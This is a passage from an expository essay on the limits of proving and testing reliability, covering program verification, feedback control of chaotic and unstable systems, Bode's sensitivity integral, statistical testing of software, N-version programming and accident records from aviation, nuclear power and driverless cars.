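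Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Normally, a single programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. A verified component fails to behave as proved only if a mistake in the specification or the tools also hides the programming mistake. The unverified code at the edges lacks this protection, but it is often only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can test it thoroughly. The researchers' own testing tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

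Ord and colleagues distinguish a calculated risk from the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and that distinction applies here too. A machine-checked proof makes errors of reasoning very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. The software on the Mars Polar Lander followed its written requirements, so proving that it met them would not have prevented the lander's loss.

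### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification*, a 1988 article in a leading computing journal, the American philosopher James Fetzer argued that attempts to prove programs correct confuse algorithms, which are logical structures, with programs, which are causal models of those structures. Logic can establish what follows from an algorithm, but not that a physical machine will behave accordingly, because people learn how machines behave only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

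Many computer scientists were furious. Ladkin (2019) recalls the dispute in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, and briefly refutes the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification requires nothing, a proof that the program meets it takes one step. This refutes the crudest version of Fetzer's claim, but such a specification is useless. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that people who verify a security system usually assume that its encryption is unbreakable, and that they must justify such assumptions but need not do so by formal proof.

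Hardware sometimes breaks an assumption that proofs about programs normally make, that memory keeps what the program stores there. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could read the same memory over and over to disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring cells, changing data it had no permission to touch. The effect appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

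Fetzer was right that a proof about code is not a proof about a machine. Every engineering calculation has the same limit. Nobody can prove from geometry that a bridge will stand, but the geometry has to be right, and engineers learn about the steel by testing it. *Program and Code* (2022) starts from the same distinction between programs as mathematical objects with an exact meaning and programs as things that run on hardware and affect the world. Verification can remove mistakes in the mathematical object, which are a common cause of software failure. Fetzer's argument rules out complete certainty but gives no reason to think that the remaining risk is large.

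### Certainty against scope

Most verified programs do narrow jobs. The philosopher Luciano Floridi suspects that this reflects a general law. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that every sufficiently expressive AI system M obeys the inequality

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

where

C(M) = 1 − (the highest probability of error on any input)

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

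C stands for certainty and S for scope. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given object. Here it is applied to the whole range of inputs (I) and of outputs (O). The constant k is the same for every system. If the conjecture is true, a system that never errs can have a scope of at most k, and any system with a wider scope must sometimes be wrong, however much training or engineering goes into it.

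Floridi calls this a conjecture and offers no proof. He cites results that suggest something similar, including the halting problem and Rice's theorem, and suspects that the conjecture will prove to be an empirical regularity. In footnotes, he credits Alberto Messina with finding errors in an earlier version of the formula. Messina also suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon information, a statistical measure that is easier to calculate. This would help because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. Floridi agrees that the change would be an improvement but leaves it for Messina to develop.

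The corrected formula still has serious problems. A footnote sets k below 1, but Kolmogorov complexity is normally counted in whole bits. A system that never errs would then need a scope of less than one bit, which rules out even the pocket calculator that Floridi describes as infallible within its limits. He could reply that a calculator is not "sufficiently expressive", but he gives no threshold for expressiveness. The measure of scope is also odd, because a very short program can list every possible string of letters. The set of all possible texts therefore has low complexity, although it is a very broad range of inputs. And a system sure to fail on just one input has a certainty of zero, so it satisfies the inequality whatever its scope.

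The intuition behind the formula may survive these objections, but proof is probably difficult because people can't specify the right answer, not because a system is broad. CompCert accepts almost any program in the language C, yet its developers could prove that the main stages of translation preserve a program's meaning, because they could state precisely what a correct translation is. Nobody can state precisely what makes a poem good or what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. Where people can specify the right answer, they can also combine a broad but fallible system with a reliable checker. For example, one program can propose code together with a proof that it works, and the checker accepts only proofs that hold, so bad proposals waste time but don't get through.

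For tasks without a precise specification, Floridi recommends a verified core surrounded by less reliable parts. He also recommends rules that require developers to measure and manage the remaining errors rather than promise that there will be none. His example is a self-driving car with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. Engineers might prove that the brakes engage within a fixed time of a warning. But if the network fails to recognise a pedestrian, the controller receives no warning and the car doesn't brake, even though the controller meets its specification.

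## Controlling by feedback what cannot be predicted

A proof about a machine depends on assumptions about the conditions it will operate in. Feedback depends less on those assumptions, because a feedback controller keeps measuring what the machine is doing and correcting the error.

### Measure, compare, correct

A car's cruise control measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. It repeats this many times a second. To take invented figures, a hill would slow the car by 10 km/h if the throttle stayed still, and the controller adds enough throttle to raise the speed by 9 km/h for each 1 km/h of error. The car then settles at an error e where

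e = 10 − 9e, so e = 1 km/h

Feedback has reduced the effect of the hill to a tenth. Like the office thermostat, the controller would respond in the same way to a headwind or a heavy trailer, without identifying the cause. Åström adds in *The Feedback Amplifier* that feedback can make good systems from bad components and stabilise an unstable system.

Feedback corrects an error only after it has appeared. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby illustrated this with a heated water bath in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The bath's thermostat cannot respond to someone approaching with a cold flask, only to the drop in temperature once the flask is in the water. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because if the temperature never changed, the thermostat would have no information to act on. A mouse that runs for its hole when it sees a cat avoids this problem, but it has to recognise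 the threat in advance.

Stronger correction reduces the error but can overshoot if it arrives late. In a shower with a long pipe, someone may turn up the heat, feel no change, turn it up again and then get scalded. A controller's designer therefore needs to know roughly how strongly and quickly the system responds. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved under broad conditions that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates. Most thermostats are far from that ideal and work well enough, but their design still relies on a little knowledge, such as the fact that heaters warm rooms.

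### What chaos does to forecasts

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules but tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change the outcome completely. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961, when he restarted a simple computer model of the weather with the number 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one.

A small error in such a system grows roughly as

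error after time t ≈ δ × exp(λt)

where δ is the initial error and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. If Δ is the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, setting Δ = δ × exp(λT) and taking logarithms gives the time T for which the forecast is useful:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 14/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of errors. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day. A forecaster who can tolerate an error a thousand times the initial one can then forecast ten days ahead, and instruments a million times more precise would extend that to thirty.

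The formula is only a guide. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare note that the error stops growing when it reaches the size of the attractor, the set of states among which the system keeps moving. *Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability* adds that the exponent strictly describes only infinitesimal errors, and that finite ones can grow at other rates. In the atmosphere, errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in whole weather systems, so better instruments probably help forecasters even less than the formula suggests.

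### Steering a chaotic system

Fast-growing errors are less of a problem for a controller, because it can measure again before they become large. If d is a system's deviation from a chosen path, and the deviation doubles at every step unless the controller adds a correction u, then

next d = 2d + u

The controller measures d to within 0.001 and sets u to minus twice the measured value. This cancels the true deviation and leaves at most twice the measurement error, so d stays below about 0.002 indefinitely. The controller only has to forecast one step at a time. A forecast of the uncontrolled system 20 steps ahead, made with the same instrument, could be wrong by about 1,000.

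Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, turned this idea into a practical method. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that would repeat forever if the system were exactly on them. They are all unstable, so the system soon leaves any orbit it comes near. The method has four steps:

1. Record one measurable quantity for long enough to find some of these orbits.
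2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance. Measure how quickly the system leaves it, and how the orbit shifts when someone slightly changes one adjustable setting.
3. Leave the system alone until it happens to pass close to the orbit.
4. Change the setting slightly, so that the next pass lands where the system's own motion carries it towards the orbit. Correct again whenever it drifts.

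Nobody needs the equations of the system for this, because all the necessary quantities come from measurements. Ott and colleagues tested it on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic example:

next x = A − x² + 0.3y

next y = x

With A at 1.4, the map has an unstable fixed point at x ≈ 0.88, where a deviation grows about 1.9 times at each step. Small changes in A held the system there. When the permitted changes were smaller, the system wandered longer before the controller could catch it. By their formula, halving the largest permitted change makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long in this example. Control was good but incomplete, because random noise occasionally knocked the system away from the fixed point, and it then moved chaotically until the controller caught it again.

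Ott and colleagues saw chaos as a possible advantage. A designer can use small corrections to choose among a chaotic system's many orbits, whereas a machine with one stable cycle needs large alterations to change its behavior much. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system between two orbits at will, without having equations for the system. So a system that is unpredictable when left alone can still be controlled, and controlling it makes it much easier to predict.

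A controller can also aim to avoid a bad outcome without dictating the system's exact path. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), corrections of at most 0.055 kept a version of Lorenz's model out of an unwanted state even though disturbances could reach 0.080. With a limit much below 0.055, no safe set of states existed. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a controller trained on data kept an eight-variable chaotic system near its original pattern of behaviour after one of the system's parameters changed.

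These are small systems. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) kept Lorenz's three-variable model in one wing of its butterfly-shaped attractor. The controller needed smaller nudges when it planned further ahead, because chaos amplified them. A real storm has far more variables. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reported no known published study that had applied this kind of control to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. The principle is well established, but that does not show that anyone can steer a hurricane.

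The controller must also be fast enough. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) studied systems that change about as fast as equipment can measure and correct them. They calculated each correction one or more cycles ahead, which worked in simulations of the Hénon map. But near the map's fixed point, each extra cycle of delay nearly doubles the effect of a measurement error, so growing errors limit a slow controller as they limit a forecaster.

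### Enough different responses

A fast and accurate controller still fails if it has no suitable response. For example, a gardener might want to keep a greenhouse at 20 °C using a heater that raises the temperature by 5 °C and a cooler that lowers it by 5 °C.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild | 25 °C | 20 °C | 15 °C |
| Hot | 30 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C |

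With all three responses, the gardener can get 20 °C in any weather. If the cooler breaks, the best available temperature on a hot day is 25 °C, so the gardener can no longer keep the same temperature in all weather.

Ashby turned this need for requisite variety into a general law. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c different outcomes. Here that is 3/2, so at least two. The reason is that the same response to two disturbances gives two different outcomes, so a single outcome requires a separate response to each disturbance. In logarithms, where V stands for the variety of each:

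V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table, and no invention could overturn it. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss options. For example, walls that halved the swings in temperature would keep a greenhouse between 17.5 and 22.5 °C without a heater or a cooler. Ashby had allowed for this with an extra term for variety that the surroundings block by themselves, so the complaint applies more to people who quote the law without that term. The law also gives only a minimum number of responses. A gardener with three different heaters has three responses but still can't cool the greenhouse.

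### Bode's sensitivity integral

Feedback can also make the effect of some disturbances worse, and extra responses do not remove this problem. The cruise control reduced the effect of a long hill to a tenth. But on a road that rises and falls every few seconds, the extra throttle for one climb may take effect on the next descent and make the speed vary more than it would without the controller.

Engineers describe a disturbance as a mixture of waves of different frequencies ω, measured in radians per second (about 6.3 rad/s is one cycle per second). The sensitivity |S(ω)| is the size of a wave's effect with feedback divided by its size without. It is 0.1 for the long hill, and above 1 wherever feedback makes matters worse. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, showed in 1945 that for a system with no unstable parts,

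∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

If the system has unstable parts, whose deviations would grow as exp(pt) without control, the total is positive:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates p)

The result requires the system to be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and its behaviour to stay the same over time. This form covers one measured quantity and one control, though mathematicians have extended it to several. The feedback must keep the whole system stable, and the response around the loop must fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Under these conditions, the total is the same for every controller.

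Reducing disturbances tenfold over a band 1 rad/s wide contributes ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 to the total. In a system with no unstable parts, the controller must add 2.3 back at other frequencies, for example by amplifying disturbances by 26% over a band 10 rad/s wide. Stein, a Honeywell engineer, called the conserved quantity "dirt" in a 1989 lecture published as *Respect the Unstable* (2003), and compared a control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

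Stein points out that real hardware responds precisely only up to a certain frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth. A designer cannot spread the amplification so thinly over high frequencies that nobody would notice it, because the machine would have to respond precisely at all of them.

### The X-29

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with wings that swept forward. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so if the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. Designers accept such instability because it can make an aircraft more efficient and more agile. The X-29's designers meant it to be only slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, but that made it very unstable at lower speeds. There the growth rate p reached 6 per second, at which a small error in pitch would double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick on a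 palm, which a pilot could not do for long.

To estimate the cost of controlling it, Stein assumed that sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s, stays at a peak M up to the available bandwidth of 40 rad/s, and equals 1 beyond that. Bode's integral then gives

3 × (ln M − 1) + 37 × ln M = 6π

40 × ln M ≈ 21.8

M ≈ 1.7

So even the best controller of this kind would make some disturbances about 70% larger. For an aircraft without the instability, the same calculation gives an increase of only 8%. A high peak in this amplification also leaves little room for errors in the engineers' model. Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that the loop had to tolerate an extra lag of an eighth of a cycle. Stein's idealised design reached only 35 degrees. Several teams had argued for years over whose design was at fault before they accepted that the aircraft was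 the problem. The X-29 flew with an exemption from the rules and completed 374 test flights without an accident.

NASA's Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked Stein's example with detailed models. The integral held to every decimal place shown, and 40 rad/s was a reasonable figure for the available bandwidth, but Stein had wrongly attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers. Grauer traced it to the actuators that move the control surfaces and to the control law, which had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 rad/s. A designer can therefore change part of what Stein had treated as fixed by the hardware. When Grauer applied the method to a newer aircraft, the X-59, an estimate based on its hardware was too optimistic. He concluded that Stein's calculation gives useful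 insight but is too imprecise for design.

### When corrections run out

Bode's integral applies to controllers that can always make a larger correction for a larger error, but real actuators have limits. If a deviation x grows at a rate px and the strongest correction reduces that rate by U, no correction can stop the growth once x exceeds U/p. Feedback can therefore stabilise an unstable machine only against disturbances below a certain size.

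A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989 when its control surfaces could not move fast enough. Saab redesigned the control laws, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993, and Saab redesigned them again, this time successfully.

Stein also applies the idea to Chernobyl, where, at low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. He estimates that in the final seconds the power doubled roughly every third of a second. That is much slower than the X-29's divergence and comparable to that of a balanced ten-foot stick, but the control rods moved too slowly to stop it, and operators had disabled automatic shutdown circuits. Stein's account is deliberately simplified, and later investigators also blamed the design of the rods, whose graphite sections could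 briefly strengthen the reaction as the rods went in.

An unstable machine also depends on its controller never failing. According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so the X-29 had three digital channels, two of which could outvote a faulty third. If each channel fails independently once in 10,000 hours, the chance that two fail in any given hour is about three in 100 million. Voting would not catch a design error shared by all three, so the aircraft also carried three simpler analogue channels.

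### Societies and AI

Ashby thought his law applied to governments too. He argued that, by the law, Hitler's control over Germany, which people called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power". He admitted that only the future could test this. The figure is hard to defend, because a dictator acts through officials, police and informers, and it depends on how many of them one counts as part of the regulator. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls such applications to institutions and nations more art than science.

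Chin and colleagues defend applying requisite variety to people and institutions by arguing that a teacher or a political party can be in control without the physical interventions that engineering definitions require. The extension works best where people can count something, as with the court that receives more fake evidence than it can examine. But Ashby's table lists every disturbance in advance, and people or AI systems that adapt to a regulator can create new ones, as when forgers learn which test the court uses and make fakes that pass it.

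Bode's integral applies to systems that respond linearly and in the same way over time. Nobody has shown that a society or an AI system meets either condition, so the result does not extend to them. When a government suppresses one problem and then meets another, the theorem gives no reason to expect the total to stay the same, as it does when Stein's dirt is moved around.

The comparison between how fast trouble grows and how fast anyone can respond transfers much more easily. If an epidemic doubles every three days and a government takes two weeks to act, cases will have grown about 25-fold in the meantime. Wiener had the same kind of worry about machines that finish before people understand what the machines are doing. Operators of a particular AI system could partly check whether they can respond in time by measuring how long they take to notice a fault and stop the system, and how much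 damage it could do in that time.

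## What testing and operating records can show

Operators can rehearse a fault to find out how quickly they notice it. Nobody can measure the rate of catastrophic failures that way, because a machine that is safe enough to use hardly ever has one. Engineers usually have a period of testing or service in which nothing serious went wrong, and they have to decide how much that proves.

### The three-over-T rule

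If a machine fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure in T hours) = exp(−λT)

Engineers who want 95% confidence rule out any rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If a machine with a constant failure rate runs for T hours without failing, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/T per hour. For example, 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. The 95% means that a machine with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. If the machine fails once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/T.

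Regulators of civil aircraft want catastrophic failure conditions, meaning faults that would probably destroy the aircraft, to occur less than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need

T = 3/10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours ≈ 342,000 years

on one unit, or about 34 years on 10,000 units running day and night. The target sounds extravagant, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it still leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many systems that could fail catastrophically, so each needs a much lower rate than the whole aircraft does.

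The rule holds only if the rate stays constant, the test resembles real use and somebody notices every failure. Even then, a spotless record may be weak evidence. Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, but it made only about 80,000 flights in that time. By the same rule, that record could show only that its fatal accident rate was below about 37 per million flights, and the rate for ordinary jets was already far lower. When a Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, the fleet's observed rate rose from zero to about 12 per million, one of the highest of any jetliner.

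### Testing software

Manufacturers can often speed up tests of physical parts by overloading them. This is seldom possible with software, which does not wear out. Its faults are usually there from the start, and each takes effect only with particular inputs.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to run a flight computer to see it fail. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. If a computer just met that target, testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

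They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

These enormous figures apply to programs that handle many inputs, such as a flight-control computer that takes ten readings a second. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 16 months of testing for the same target. Testing is therefore more practical for an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 realistic tests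 without a failure, which is laborious but possible.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t hours without a failure. On their assumptions,

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t/(t + s)

A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, an observer must either watch the program run that long or start with strong reasons to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons too weak. For example, if a company's last ten products all met the target and nothing else is known about its methods, their formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Formal verification helps, but it doesn't show whether the specification fits the real world.

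During testing of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures less than quadrupled. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would start counting running time from zero after each one.

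According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, recognises that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Engineers may be able to build such software, but they cannot demonstrate its reliability beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex programs, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. The evidence came from many copies that had been in service for a long time. On 15 January 1990, a mistake in the recovery software caused trouble to spread from switch to switch and disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, as much downtime as the limit would have allowed in 180 years.

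### Programs that fail together

Voting among several computers, as on the X-29, protects against the breakdown of one but not against a mistake in a program they all run. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, a number became too large for the space the navigation software had reserved for it. The backup computer, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after ignition. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but that rocket followed a different path early in its flight, so the software's record there did not show that it would work on Ariane 5.

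An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs from the same specification, a method called N-version programming. Butler and Finelli work out what it would achieve if the programs failed independently. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a million, and the system fails when at least two are wrong at once. There are three possible pairs, so

P(system fails on one input) ≈ 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

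Assuming independence, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours at one input a second. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can only put the chance of failure in an hour between zero and about 1%.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a test that John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran in 1984. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

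Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave correct results in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. The published failure rates imply that this would have happened in only about 126 cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these two possibilities. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake, so the cause was not just a shared teacher.

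Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million, but the pair actually fails together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

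Advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program and concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence of some gain over a single version. The method helps most where a disagreement between versions can trigger a safe response. For example, Swedish railway engineers installed paired programs that turned the signals red if their results differed.

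*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, giving them the same specification and using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more of these failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The researchers traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Letting every possible group of three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. This was a large improvement, but much smaller than independence would predict, which was an average of less than one failure.

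Testing whether programs fail independently cannot justify multiplying their failure rates. If three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours but share a fault that appears once in ten million hours, engineers could run them for a century and probably never see them fail together. They might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

### The record of the jetliners

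The safety record of airliners is the best evidence against the strong reading of the argument about waywardness, that engineers can never make serious surprises rare enough. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 0.09 per million flights, or about one fatal accident in every 11 million.

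The figures depend somewhat on what one counts. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, while Airbus counted three. IATA's count is higher partly because it includes propeller aircraft. Airbus also left out the year's deadliest crash, in which an Air India Boeing 787 killed 260 people in June, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including it would raise Airbus' rate from 0.09 to about 0.11, which is still very low. The ten-year averages Airbus prefers are less sensitive to a single crash.

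Large commercial jets have also flown far more hours than engineers could have tested beforehand. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives a total of 1.97 billion flight hours since 1959, including 78 million in 2025. Even this total is less than the three billion failure-free hours needed to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. The record therefore shows that jets are extremely safe, but not that each critical system meets its target.

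John Downer, whose account of Aloha 243 treated some accidents as unavoidable, tried to explain this success in *Rational Accidents* (2024). In his view, manufacturers achieve such low failure rates by changing their designs slowly, so that experience with one aircraft still applies to the next. Airlines fly the aircraft for an enormous number of hours, which exposes rare faults, and investigators study the crashes so that engineers can correct the causes. Much of what engineers know about reliability came from this service, although the certification paperwork gives the impression that they knew it in advance.

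In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described stepwise improvement as a source of trust, and the early history of jets fits Downer's account well. People died while the industry learned, and Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents and 30,434 deaths on board since 1959. A technology that follows this path may therefore be much more dangerous in its first decade than in its sixth.

Design stability is less likely to explain the whole improvement. In the newest generation of aircraft in Airbus' statistics, computers interpret the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits. This was a large change, yet over the past ten years these aircraft have had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's rate. The first of them, the Airbus A320, had three fatal crashes between 1988 and 1992. Investigators blamed these mainly on the crews' actions, including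 confusion about what the automation was doing. Airlines and manufacturers then learned to use the automation better. Constant exposure and correction may therefore matter more than keeping design changes small.

Finding a fault does not guarantee that it will be fixed in time, either. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after new software repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the fleet for well over a year.

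### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear power is a harder case because its accidents can do more damage and there is much less operating experience to learn from. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, or roughly 175 million hours. Jetliners now fly that many hours in a little over two years. A single plant's record of 40 years without core damage, meaning serious overheating of its fuel, shows only that its yearly risk of such damage is below about 7.5%.

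Engineers calculate the risk of a nuclear reactor accident by listing the events that could start one, estimating how often each happens, and multiplying by the chances that the safety systems fail. For existing Western plants, the result is often about one case of core damage in 20,000 reactor-years, or fewer. International guidelines set a limit of one in 10,000 for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones.

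Since 1979, five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, several times worse than the calculations suggest. But a tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors together, so one can also count three accidents instead of five. If m is the expected number and accidents happen independently, the chance of seeing at least k is

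P(at least k) = 1 − exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!)

Over 20,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 20,000 gives m = 1 and a rate of one in 10,000 gives m = 2. The chance of a record at least as bad as the real one is then:

| Way of counting | If the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five damaged reactors | 0.4% | 5% |
| Three accidents | 8% | 32% |

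The record is strong evidence against the calculations if each reactor is counted separately, and rather weak evidence if each accident is counted once. Counting accidents is better for testing whether events are independent, but a calculation that treats neighbouring reactors separately has already left out the possibility that one wave hits them all.

The physicist Suvrat Raju went further in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016). He used Bayesian methods to compare the industry's calculated accident frequencies with the operating record, and concluded that the record is enough to rule them out with very high confidence, even if safety standards differ between countries and have changed over time. His conclusion is easiest to accept for the lowest frequencies. Critics of the industry could also add to the record smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, such as those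 at Fermi 1 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

Defenders reply that Chernobyl's design would never have received a licence in the West, that Fukushima's owner had ignored warnings about tsunamis, and that operators have improved their plants after each accident. Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) examines such replies. Each reply has some merit, but together they can excuse almost any accident, since investigators nearly always find an unusual design, a broken rule or a lesson that operators have since learned. A fair comparison would specify in advance which reactors count and which causes the calculation covers.

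The dispute will be even harder to settle for new designs, some of which have calculated rates of core damage below one in a million reactor-years. Confirming such a rate from experience would take a fleet as large as the world's present one, about 440 reactors, all of the new design and running for nearly 7,000 years without core damage. Downer thinks that reactors cannot become reliable the way airliners did, because there are too few of them, their designs vary too much, and society cannot accept enough accidents. If many countries built the same small reactor, the numbers and the variety of designs could change, but society still could not accept enough accidents.

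### Automated driving

Self-driving cars have something that reactors lack, which is a great deal of exposure at a tolerable cost per failure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how much exposure they would need in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then having about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the three-over-T rule, with miles in place of hours, gives

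3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that self-driving cars are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To show that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with the usual statistical safeguards, it would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

By the end of September 2025, Waymo, the American company with the largest driverless taxi service, had logged about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars drove about 30 million of those miles from July through September. At that pace, they would pass 275 million miles by the end of 2026 and take about 90 years to reach 11 billion.

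Deaths are too rare for the mileage so far to show much about how the death rate compares with that of human drivers. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and someone in another car died. Statistics for human drivers include such crashes, so a fair comparison has to include this one, even though the taxi did not cause it.

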